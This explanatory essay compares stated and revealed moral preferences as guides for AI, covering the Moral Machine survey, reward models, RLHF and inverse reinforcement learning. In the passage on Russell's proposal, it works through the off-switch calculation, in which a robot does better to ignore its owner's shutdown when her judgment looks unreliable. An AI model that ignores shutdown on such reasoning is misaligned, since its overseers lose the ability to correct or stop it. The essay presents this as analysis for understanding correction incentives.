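# Stated and Revealed Moral Preferences as Guides for AI Behavior

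## Stated and revealed moral preferences, and how they reach an AI system

Moral preferences are people's views about which acts and outcomes are right or better. Researchers learn about them by asking people and by watching what they choose, and the two methods often give different results. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because developers use both kinds of evidence to decide how a system such as a chatbot or a self-driving car should behave.

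Marta, an imaginary driver, tells a pollster that a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash should ignore the victims' ages, because every life counts the same. The pollster then shows her a drawing of a crash in which the car will hit either a child or an old man, and she chooses to spare the child. That afternoon she drives home at ten miles an hour over the limit, through streets where children and old men both cross. Her driving fits neither answer. An engineer who wanted a car to act on Marta's values could build three different cars, depending on whether the design followed her stated principle, her choice in the drawing, or her own driving.

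Each part of Marta's behavior has real counterparts. An ethics commission of the German transport ministry ruled out age as a factor in crash decisions. But in *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), volunteers who had to steer a simulated car toward one of two obstacles spared children in about 90% of cases and the elderly in about 10%. Those rates pool all the pairings, so they don't show how often volunteers spared a child over an elderly person. The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) surveyed about 2,700 American drivers. About 61% called driving 10 mph over the limit on residential streets very or extremely dangerous, and 37% admitted doing it in the past 30 days.

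### The terms and where they come from

A *stated preference* is what a person says they prefer or think right, in a survey, an interview or written instructions. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices when those choices have real consequences. A *case judgment* is a person's verdict on one described situation, rather than on a general rule. Marta's reply about age is a stated preference, and her sparing of the child is a case judgment. An observer could infer a revealed preference from her speed on the way home.

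The distinction comes from economics. In the 1870s, the founders of modern demand theory explained purchases by utility, which they understood as felt pleasure and which nobody could observe. The economist Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that economists in the 1930s reduced utility to a ranking of better and worse. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed starting from the choice itself, without appealing to mental states. His core requirement was consistency, meaning that somebody who picks A when B is available should pick B only when A is unavailable. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left that consumer better off.

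The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem case for this program. A polite dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices violate the consistency requirement, although her behavior is ordinary. She likes apples but doesn't take the last piece of fruit. People follow many moral rules like hers, and a record of their choices alone does not show those rules.

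Asking people is also justified because they have preferences about things they never get to choose, which shopping data cannot capture. Marta may have a preference about how every car on the road should treat pedestrians, for example, but none of her purchases can show what it is.

### Three gaps between saying and doing

Marta's case contains three gaps between what people say and what they do, though writers on AI often speak of only one. We can learn little about any one of these gaps from evidence about the others.

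**A general rule against a particular case.** Neither of Marta's answers to the pollster had consequences for her, so the stakes cannot explain why they conflict. Perhaps she had not thought of children when she endorsed the rule. Perhaps the drawing aroused a sympathy that she would not want traffic rules to be based on. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for the same kind of conflict in language models. They asked each model a general question, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then posed specific cases, such as a car that must hit five pedestrians or swerve into someone else. They call the answers to the specific cases "revealed" preferences, but nothing followed from those answers, so they measured the gap between a rule and a judgment about a case.

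In a hypothetical choice, the person knows that nothing will follow; in a consequential choice, the person believes that it will have real effects on someone. A realistic scenario can still be hypothetical, which is easy to miss in crash studies. Sütfeld and colleagues compared text on a screen with an immersive virtual street, in some conditions giving participants only 1.2 seconds to decide. The format did not strongly influence decisions, though in one of their two studies the realistic scenes raised the value that participants placed on the elderly. These results are good evidence about the effect of format but no evidence about how the same volunteers would steer a real car, because they knew in every version that nobody would come to harm. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* sensibly separates studies of what people claim is right from studies of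 what they actually do, and counts several simulator experiments in the first group.

**A choice in the moment against a judgment on reflection.** Marta's speeding is as consequential as a choice can be, and she may still regret it. The speeding figures from Zhang and Steinbach do not prove that anybody acts against their own view, since 61 and 37 add up to less than 100 and the two groups might not overlap at all. Their figures on phones leave no such room. About 91% of drivers called reading on a phone at the wheel very or extremely dangerous, and 38% had read a text or email while driving in the past month, so more than a quarter of drivers must have done both. (These are admissions rather than observations, and the true share could well be higher.)

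Economists have terms for this third gap. In *How are preferences revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) contrast revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, with normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They expect the two to diverge more when people choose passively, face complex options, have little experience, are targeted by marketing, or trade off the present against the future. Philosophers also speak of reflective endorsement, the approval a person would still give after taking the time to consider the facts and reasons carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that there seems to be no easy way to work out from a person's present preferences what they would endorse on reflection.

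The speeding driver isn't obviously the one making a mistake. In *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 16,000 American drivers, and 49% agreed that it is safer for them to drive with the flow of traffic than to obey the limit. In focus groups, drivers also mentioned personal freedom and relieving boredom. One driver may go 40 mph because they judge it safer and another because of a lapse, and their speed alone doesn't distinguish the two.

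### Three routes into an AI system

Stated preferences usually reach an AI system through a *behavior specification*, a document that sets out how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Staff write its rules and principles, sometimes after consulting the public. Developers then train the model toward responses that fit the document, for instance by having people or another model grade them against it. The document describes the *value target*, the standard of conduct that developers want the system to meet. Unlike a record of people's choices, it can include the reasons for a principle. It has the same weakness as Marta's first answer, which is that its writers cannot foresee every case.

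Case judgments enter through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. An appendix to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask a person to choose the better one in each pair. They use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses in line with people's choices. They then adjust the original model so that its responses get higher scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. A variant called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the original model directly on the comparisons.

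People often call these comparisons revealed preferences, but a paid rater who prefers one response to another normally bears no consequences of the choice. The rater also works under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests how well such ratings match what the same people say they want. In it, 1,396 people scored the importance of qualities such as factuality and safety, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Among responses to the same prompt, each standard deviation of extra length went with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, although the survey had never mentioned length. A developer who trains on the ratings alone therefore risks teaching the model to be long-winded. People who cared more about a quality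 did not reliably favor responses that scored higher on a simple text measure of it, such as a count of cautionary phrases for safety. They did favor models that *other* participants had perceived as strong on that quality, which suggests that their stated priorities were meaningful but mostly not captured by features a program can count.

Revealed preferences reach an AI system through *engagement*, which is behavior a platform can count, such as clicks, replies, reposts and time spent. A typical ranking system estimates how likely a user is to click on, answer or keep watching each item. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the item with the highest total at the top of the feed. Engagement comes close to Samuelson's idea of revealed preference because users give up their time for it. It records their choice in the moment but doesn't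 measure whether they are glad of it an hour later.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) directly compares written instructions with past choices as guides for an AI agent. Its 267 participants chose from 13 pairs of lotteries, with real money at stake, and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw a person's past choices predicted 74% of that person's new ones, compared with 71% for an agent that saw the instructions. Most of the gap came from participants' trouble wording the instructions, since instructions written by an AI worked about as well as past choices. It is unclear how far this result applies to moral preferences. A lottery affects only the person who picks it, and even a perfect prediction of how Marta will drive would not settle whether she ought to drive that way.

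### Turning choices into numbers

Reward models and many crash studies rely on the same piece of mathematics, or a close relative of it, to get from choices to values. It is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

P is the probability that the chooser picks a over b, and u(a) and u(b) are utilities, numbers for how much the chooser values each option. Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and as the gap widens the probability approaches 1. Solving for the gap gives

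u(a) − u(b) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose 100 people see a crash in which the car will hit either a child or an adult, and 90 of them spare the child. The gap between child and adult is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. Another 100 people choose between the adult and an elderly person, and 75 spare the adult, so that gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. The model adds the two gaps, which puts 3.30 between the child and the elderly person. Converting 3.30 back to a probability gives 0.96, so the model predicts that about 96 people in 100 would spare the child over the elderly person, a pairing nobody has seen yet. If a survey of that pairing found only 80, the model would be wrong about these people.

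A reward model works the same way, with a neural network supplying the utilities. For each pair, training computes a penalty, −ln(P), for the choice the person made, and adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. If the network scores the preferred response one point above the other, P is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If it scores that response one point lower, the penalty is 1.31.

Only the differences between utilities affect the predictions. Adding 50 to every utility leaves every prediction the same, so there is no zero point below which an option counts as forbidden. A rater who finds both responses unacceptable can only report which is worse.

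*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula, which it says often fail in practice. The first is that preferences are transitive, so anyone who ranks a over b and b over c also ranks a over c. The second is that a single number captures everything the chooser cares about, which is hard to reconcile with the view that no amount of kindness makes up for a lie. The third is that the probability depends only on the difference in utility. The fourth is that choices are independent of one another and unaffected by who is choosing.

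That last assumption matters a lot when developers pool many people's choices. Say that 60 raters always prefer a blunt answer and 40 always prefer a gentle one. The model returns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, which describes a single chooser with a mild preference for bluntness, though none of the raters fits that description. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the model as a local approximation, rather than as a claim that human values are literally a single number.

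A further assumption, which may matter most for moral questions, is that mistakes are random and average out. Raters who favor long answers and drivers who speed out of boredom err consistently in one direction, and no amount of data will remove that bias from the fitted utilities.

Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that AI developers tend to treat preferences as values in concrete form. People disagree about whether they should. Some would have developers ask the public and build on its stated answers, while others would have systems learn from what people do. A third group would correct preferences for error and haste before using them, and a fourth would rely on norms and reasons that do not reduce to preferences. The disagreement depends on five questions: whether hypothetical answers predict real choices, how much the wording of a question changes the answer,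 whether moral judgments hold across time and cultures, whether the actions or the stated values are mistaken when the two conflict, and whether people want machines to act as they themselves would.

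## The case for asking the public

The view that AI systems should follow the public's stated answers starts from the fact that people cannot opt out of a machine's decisions. An eighty-year-old who has never owned a car will still cross streets full of self-driving ones, and whatever their makers decide about braking and swerving will apply to her. She has a claim to a say in those decisions for much the same reason that she has a vote, and her right to vote does not depend on her knowledge of ethics.

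Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) also argue in *The Moral Machine experiment* that even if ethicists agreed on how a car should handle an unavoidable crash, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the solution and refused to use the cars. This practical argument differs from the neighbor's, because a company could win acceptance through marketing without giving her any say.

Experts also disagree with each other. The German ethics commission that ruled out age as a factor took no clear position on whether engineers may program a car to sacrifice a few people to save many. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists. But he regrets that German citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, especially where the specialists were divided, as Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair report in *The Use and Abuse of Moral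 Preferences* (2024).

When a machine is new, there may be no behavior to learn from. In a 2020 reply to two critics, Awad and colleagues pointed out that until self-driving cars go on sale, nobody can observe which ones consumers choose, so anyone who wants to settle the ethics before then has to rely on hypothetical choices. Human driving is a poor substitute because drivers who die in a crash cannot report whether they faced a dilemma, and survivors may not have noticed one. Most drivers also react by reflex, while the engineers who write a car's software have time to think. This argument gets weaker once a machine is in wide use, and it hardly applies to chatbots, whose makers can see what users do every day.

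Usage records, however, cover only users. Surveys can also reach nonusers such as cyclists, parents of small children and people who have never owned a car, if researchers make the effort to find them.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues opened in June 2016. Visitors see a drawing of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on what the car should do. Each session has 13 crashes. Each group contains one to five of 20 possible characters, which include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

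Each session includes two crashes for each of six contrasts: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit people against large ones, and high social status against low. A thirteenth crash is completely random. In all thirteen, the program also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine dimensions in total. Awad and colleagues calculate in their supplement that about 26 million different crashes are possible.

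The site went viral. The 2018 paper draws on 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

### How conjoint analysis separates the preferences

A visitor who spares two girls crossing on green over an old man crossing on red might care about age, number, sex or the law. To separate these, the team used *conjoint analysis*, which estimates the weight of each feature from choices between options that differ in several features at once. Its measure is the average marginal component effect, which the paper also calls the average marginal causal effect. For age, this is the probability that people spare a group when it is young minus the probability when it is old, averaged over everything else that varies.

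In a hypothetical survey, 400 people choose whether to spare a child or an old man on a crossing. For 200 of them, the child has a green light and the old man a red one, and 180 spare the child. For the other 200, the lights are reversed, and 120 spare the child.

| | Spared with green light | Spared with red light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Old man | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
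| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 | |

The effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, and the effect of crossing legally is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Both numbers come from the same 400 answers, which is how the team could study nine dimensions at once. When the two preferences conflicted, 120 of 200 people spared a jaywalking child over a law-abiding old man, a result that separate questions about age and jaywalking would not have shown.

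The result depends on the mix of cases. If 300 of the 400 answers had concerned a child with a green light, and people had judged each case exactly as before, the child's average would have risen to about 0.83 and the effect of age to 0.65. Awad and colleagues correct for uneven mixes by reweighting the answers, but even a balanced mix of imaginary crashes differs from the mix on real roads.

Paulo and colleagues list all nine effects. Because each crash in these comparisons sets a group against its opposite, an effect converts into an approximate share of choices by the formula (1 + effect) / 2, which gives the last column here:

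| Spared more often | Effect | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

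Visitors chose against even the strongest preference about one time in five. Some who spared a dog over a human may have done so because the human was jaywalking, or because they did not want the car to swerve. Others may have misread the drawing. Visitors who opened the written description showed stronger preferences, so Awad and colleagues suspect that their figures understate how strong the preferences are.

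The team also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Visitors were most inclined to spare the baby, then the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The criminal ranked below the dog and above only the cat.

Awad and colleagues describe the top three preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics policymakers should consider. One of the three, the preference for the young, conflicts with the German rule. The researchers warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child. About 490,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences, though several preferences varied in strength between groups of countries.

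### From answers to decisions

A car could not follow a list of effects alone. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure that a car could follow, built from about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people in an earlier batch of Moral Machine data.

They began by fitting a separate model to each person's choices. The model describes an outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs it involves, and gives each number a weight. The weighted sum is the outcome's utility, and the probability that the person picks outcome x over outcome z is

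P(x over z) = Φ(β · x − β · z)

where β is the person's list of weights and Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 much as the Bradley–Terry formula does. Next they averaged the 1.3 million lists of weights into one. When a car meets a new case, it works out the utility of each available outcome from the average weights and takes the highest. The averaging is there for speed, since a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models. Noothigattu and colleagues would also use the vote only as a last resort, after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma and every legal rule had failed to settle it.

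Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule, which can normally change who wins an election, makes no difference to their summary model. The outcome with the highest average utility is always at least a joint winner under any rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike and never penalizes an outcome for gaining support. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) reaches a similar result for other ways of defining the better outcome, including as the one a majority prefers. It also warns that such a system needs protection against people who lie about their preferences or vote several times.

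The proof applies to the summary, though, and the averaging that produces it can let a minority with extreme weights override the majority. Suppose three voters each give one point for every person spared, and the third gives six extra points for a child. The car can spare two adults or one child. The first two voters favor the adults by 2 to 1, and the third favors the child by 7 to 2. The average bonus for a child is two points, so the child wins by 3 to 2, even though two of the three voters would have spared the adults.

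Such mismatches were rare in the Moral Machine data. On 3,000 test cases, the summary picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But these figures measure agreement with models of people, and those models may be rough because each person had made only about 14 choices on average. In simulations with artificial voters, where the right answer was known, even 30 choices per voter gave only 84.3% accuracy, and 100 gave 92.4%. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or ill-informed answers to cancel out, though a prejudice that most voters share would not.

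Other designs give public opinion a narrower role. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, set out to bring people's priorities into the matching. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient, and Freedman's team used their answers to calculate a weight for each type. The algorithm still looks first for the plans that treat the most patients. It uses the weights only to break ties, choosing the plan whose patients have the highest total weight.

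Noothigattu and colleagues object that these weights measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much more they value the treatment. Suppose the weights are 9 for a young patient, 3 for a middle-aged one and 1 for an old one, so that nine people in ten would choose the young patient over the old one. A plan that treats one young and two old patients scores 11, and a plan that treats three middle-aged patients scores 9. The first plan wins only because the algorithm counts a patient preferred by nine times as many people as nine times as valuable to treat, although nobody asked the workers how much more they valued treating one patient than another.

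WeBuildAI, a project with the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue, chose whom to ask more carefully. It had to decide which of several hundred organizations, such as food pantries, should receive each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and models built from their answers predicted their choices about 90% of the time. Of all these systems, it comes closest to the idea that people affected by a machine's decisions should shape them. This approach would be hard to use for self-driving cars, because their decisions affect almost everyone who crosses a street.

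Recent surveys have mostly tried to improve the questions. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, dropped gender and social status. They had 89 students at Dutch universities weigh physical harm, psychological harm, responsibility for the danger, legality, environmental harm and "fair innings", meaning whether the victim has had the chance to live a full life. They never set a death against a minor injury, because they expected physical harm to outweigh everything else. The fitted weights predicted 63.8% of choices, so a car that used them would often contradict the choices of the students who supplied them. The preferences of 89 students are also hardly "societal", and Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the sample limits how far the results apply to other cultures.

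Rafiee, in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), surveyed Australians on six crashes and left out choices by age or other personal traits as discriminatory. Participants read about the legal position in each case and could ask the car to choose at random among the justifiable outcomes. Rafiee thinks such polls can help in developing moral algorithms but cannot settle which ones carmakers should use. (OpenAI and Anthropic have also consulted the public about the behavior of their chatbots.)

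### Whether majority opinion carries authority

The philosopher John Harris attacks the approach in *The Immoral Machine* (2019). He breaks the Moral Machine's argument into four steps: researchers find out what the public prefers, announce that the public therefore accepts it, treat that acceptance as a moral license, and conclude that carmakers may let their vehicles kill people outside to save those inside. Harris thinks all four steps fail. In his view, polling people on ethics is like settling whether the world is flat by asking which answer they prefer. He also denies that quick clicks in something like a computer game amount to public morality, which he sees as having developed slowly through history, literature and personal experience.

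In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Jaques (2019) considers it plainly wrong that visitors favored executives over homeless people. People choose from bias when they have so little else to go on. Constitutions protect minorities because majorities get such things wrong.

Awad and colleagues can answer that they never claimed this kind of authority for the public. They write in the 2018 paper that policymakers need not follow public opinion, even about children, and that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the "primary arbiter" of policy. Their supplement adds that they do not endorse valuing any human above another. In the 2020 reply, they again say their aim is to make policymakers aware of what citizens want, and they grant that people would probably be unhappy to see a car act on their own bias against low-status victims.

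That answers Harris's criticism as it applies to the survey, but the view he criticizes does have supporters. The 2018 paper also describes, with approval, a future in which machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once the community has decided what is right. Three of its authors helped Noothigattu build the voting system, which uses the public's answers to decide the cases that law and engineering leave open.

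Paulo and colleagues offer a stronger defense. Majorities can be wrong, but so can philosophers, and research has cast doubt on the idea that professional philosophers' moral intuitions are more reliable than other people's. In a democracy, public preferences may also change the law, within constitutional limits. But Paulo and colleagues accept that we must be able to dismiss a majority that wants to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons. A survey cannot show which reasons are dubious, so anyone who accepts this needs a further standard to decide which answers count. The answers alone therefore cannot supply the value target.

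The law raises a separate difficulty. Harris cites an 1884 English case in which a court convicted shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, even though they did it to survive. Paulo and colleagues reply that the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas a legislature writes rules for cars in advance and can change the law if it needs to. The philosopher Etienne complains, in Rafiee's summary, that the Moral Machine ignored legal issues that could have changed people's answers. Visitors learned whether pedestrians were crossing legally, but not who would be liable for the deaths. Later researchers can easily fix this omission, as Rafiee did.

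Jaques's main objection is that an algorithm is a policy, while the Moral Machine asks people to judge single events. Sparing a baby over an old woman may seem right in one crash, but as a rule for every car it would make supermarket parking lots too dangerous for the elderly to go shopping. A rule against sparing jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. The parking lot example is exaggerated, and it conflicts with another criticism Jaques endorses, that such crashes are extremely rare. If they are, the rule would stop few elderly people from shopping. But it would still imply that their lives count for less, which is a good reason to ask the public about rules as well as crashes.

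None of this shows that the public is the wrong group to ask. Jaques would like a game as entertaining as the Moral Machine that asks people the policy questions. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) did ask about policies, and most participants chose equal treatment on most questions when it was an option.

A more ordinary problem is that visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population by age, gender, income and education, and only the preference for pedestrians changed much. This helps, although it assumes that the older women who visited the site think like those who did not. The researchers also suggest that their visitors resemble the people most likely to buy self-driving cars. That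 may be true, but relying on it gives up one of the best arguments for surveys, that they can include people like Marta's neighbor.

Engineers who build self-driving cars complain that these dilemmas hardly ever happen and that talking about them frightens the public away from a technology that should save lives. Awad and colleagues respond that nobody knows how often the dilemmas happen, and that we need to agree on an answer in advance however rare they are. That is reasonable, but rarity does affect how useful the answer is. The visitors' task was also artificial because they were told exactly who would die, which no car will ever be able to predict with certainty. Awad and colleagues mention a more common problem, in which nobody has to die and the car must divide a small risk among the people around it. A car does this whenever it sets its distance from a cyclist with a truck in the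 next lane, but the Moral Machine did not include such cases.

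## The case for learning from what people do

Drivers leave a gap when they overtake a cyclist, though hardly anyone could say beforehand how many inches wide it should be. People who want AI systems to learn from behavior start from cases like this, where a choice reveals information that the person could not have given in an interview.

Economists also argue that stating a preference requires little sacrifice. Marta gives up nothing by telling a pollster that she would gladly drive further to keep traffic away from a school. But making the detour every morning takes time and gas, and she would hardly do it unless something about the school route mattered to her.

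Ellis and Huang note that a written statement can in principle be as precise as its writer likes, whereas a handful of choices will always fit many different preferences. In practice, though, writers leave things out. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveler who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Similarly, it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should weigh one aim against another, which is why Abbeel and Ng proposed in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that machines learn from an expert's demonstrations.

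Behavior is also plentiful, and it often leaves traces. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that finds a spotless carpet beside a paved path. The robot can infer that people have avoided walking on the carpet, although it never saw them do so and nobody told it to stay off.

### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has built a general theory of AI design on this idea. He proposes three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. These principles would replace the usual approach, in which people write down an objective and a machine pursues it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that, outside the laboratory,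 people have very little chance of writing the objective completely and correctly.

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 30% chance of leaving her 10 points worse off. Going ahead is worth 4 points on average. If the robot lets her switch it off, and she does so exactly when the plan is bad, the average rises to 7. A robot that was certain of its objective would expect no gain from waiting for her. But the calculation depends on her judgment. If she switches the robot off at random half the time, the average falls to 2, and the robot would do better to ignore her.

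Russell defines behavior very broadly. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he includes requests, refusals to answer a question, and everything people have ever written or filmed. Much of that consists of stated preferences, which he wants machines to treat as evidence about a larger set of preferences. For example, someone who asks a robot for coffee at a desert gas station that has run out would probably accept tea, and would not want the robot to come back ten days later with a cup from the nearest town.

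Russell also says that people often fail to act on their preferences. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo, played losing moves. An observer who assumed that he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. Russell adds that people are short-sighted and weak-willed, and do things in anger that they later regret. Earlier commitments also limit their choices. Russell could have been trading stocks on his phone during the interview, but an observer could infer little about how he feels about stocks from the fact that he kept answering questions, because he had promised to do the interview. A machine therefore needs a good account of human psychology before it can learn much from human behavior.

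### From observed actions to an inferred reward

The main technique for this kind of learning is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses observed behavior to infer a reward, a number for how good each result is. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for behavior that scores highly. Andrew Ng and Russell gave three procedures for solving the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behavior was the best possible, but most later methods allow for mistakes.

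Marta's drive to work shows the steps. The first is to record what she does. For 100 mornings, she chooses between two routes that don't pass a school, and she takes the one that is two minutes faster 88 times. Then roadworks change her options. The route that is two minutes faster now passes a school, and she takes it on only 27 mornings out of 100.

Next, the designer assumes a model of how the person chooses. A common one uses the formula behind the Bradley–Terry model, in which people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones by mistake. The designer must also decide what the reward can depend on, which here is the route's travel time in minutes and whether it passes a school.

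The last step is to find the reward that best explains the record. Without the school, the gap in reward between the routes is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The faster route saves two minutes, so each minute saved is worth about 1. With the school, the gap is ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, so passing the school must lower the reward by about 3. Marta acts as if passing the school were as bad as three extra minutes of driving. The inferred reward also lets us predict choices she has never faced. If a route past a school saved her five minutes, the gap would be 5 − 3 = 2, and the model predicts that she would take it about 88% of the time.

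The number 3 does not show why she avoids the school. She may worry about the children, or she may dislike the speed camera outside. Both motives fit the 200 mornings equally well, but only the first is moral. To tell them apart, the designer would need to add a feature for the camera and observe her on some mornings when it was gone.

Travelers make a decision at every junction, and each decision depends on the roads beyond it. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess at the rewards, works out which trips a person with those rewards would take, compares them with the actual trips, adjusts the guess, and repeats the process. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied this to a worldwide network of about 200 million road segments, using trips that people had made with the app's navigation switched on. The rewards depended on expected travel time, distance,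 road surface, speed limit and similar features, and the method inferred how travelers weigh these without having to ask them. For cars, the routes predicted from the inferred rewards exactly matched the drivers' routes on about 50% of trips, compared with 43% for the best hand-designed formula, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24.1%.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method to moral behavior in *Culturally-attuned AI*. They had 300 Americans play a video game in which two cooks make onion soup in separate kitchens. The player's onions were close to the stove and the other cook's were far away, so the player could help by handing over onions, though this lowered their own score. Players did not know that a program controlled the other cook. In the first round, the 110 participants who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions per soup on average,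 and the 190 who identified as White shared 0.14. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group, and the one learned from the Latino players put a higher value on the other cook having an onion. The researchers then gave these reward functions to agents in a new task, where an agent could keep its money or donate some to a poorer one. The agent with the Latino players' reward function donated more often.

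This shows that a machine can learn something like generosity from people's behavior and apply it to a different task. It is weaker evidence that the machine learned the players' values. Oliveira and colleagues never had people play the donation task, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ there in the same way. They also specified by hand that money in the new task corresponds to onions in the old one. The players' behavior also varied between rounds. Those who received help in the second round shared about twice as many onions in the third as in the first, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. Oliveira and colleagues also warn that an agent that learns from a community can pick up its prejudices along with its generosity.

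### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment is the most direct test of whether an AI agent learns more from people's choices or from their written instructions. Both agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One saw only a person's 13 earlier choices, and the other saw only instructions the person had written with those choices on screen for reference. Participants had reason to write carefully, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent picked by following their instructions.

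The agent given the person's choices predicted 74% of new choices, and the agent given instructions predicted 71%, a difference of less than half a question in 13. The difference looks larger when compared with the 65% predicted by an agent with no information about the person, since the instructions added six points to that and the choices added nine. The advantage also owes little to the AI's abilities, because a standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices scored 75%.

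As few as two informative choices were enough for the agent to match its performance with the written instructions. Two choices between closely matched lotteries were enough, as were two from a set designed to detect departures from the textbook theory of risk. With two easy choices, in which one lottery was plainly better, the agent reached only 68%, because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

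Most of the gap disappeared when Claude read a participant's 13 choices and wrote the instructions itself, which raised the score to 73%. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' and contained much more about expected value. Written instructions can therefore convey what the choices reveal. But Claude based its instructions on the choices, so this result does not show that better questions would have drawn the same information from people who had never made such choices. The improvement also did not appear in a repeat of the analysis with GPT-5.4, whose instructions did no better than the participants' own.

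Results varied widely between participants. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The advantage of choices was greatest for people who often departed from the textbook theory, perhaps because their preferences take more words to describe. Among participants for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent when asked which of the two should act for them, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. So a developer who lets users decide between writing instructions and sharing their history cannot count on them to choose well.

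The experiment was about risk and included no moral questions. It also used people's later choices to measure what they wanted. That is reasonable for lotteries, but in a dispute about whether behavior reflects values, it would assume the answer. Ellis and Huang make the same point about cases where people give in to temptation or say what sounds respectable, since it may be unclear which of their preferences are the true ones.

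### Opposite rewards behind the same behavior

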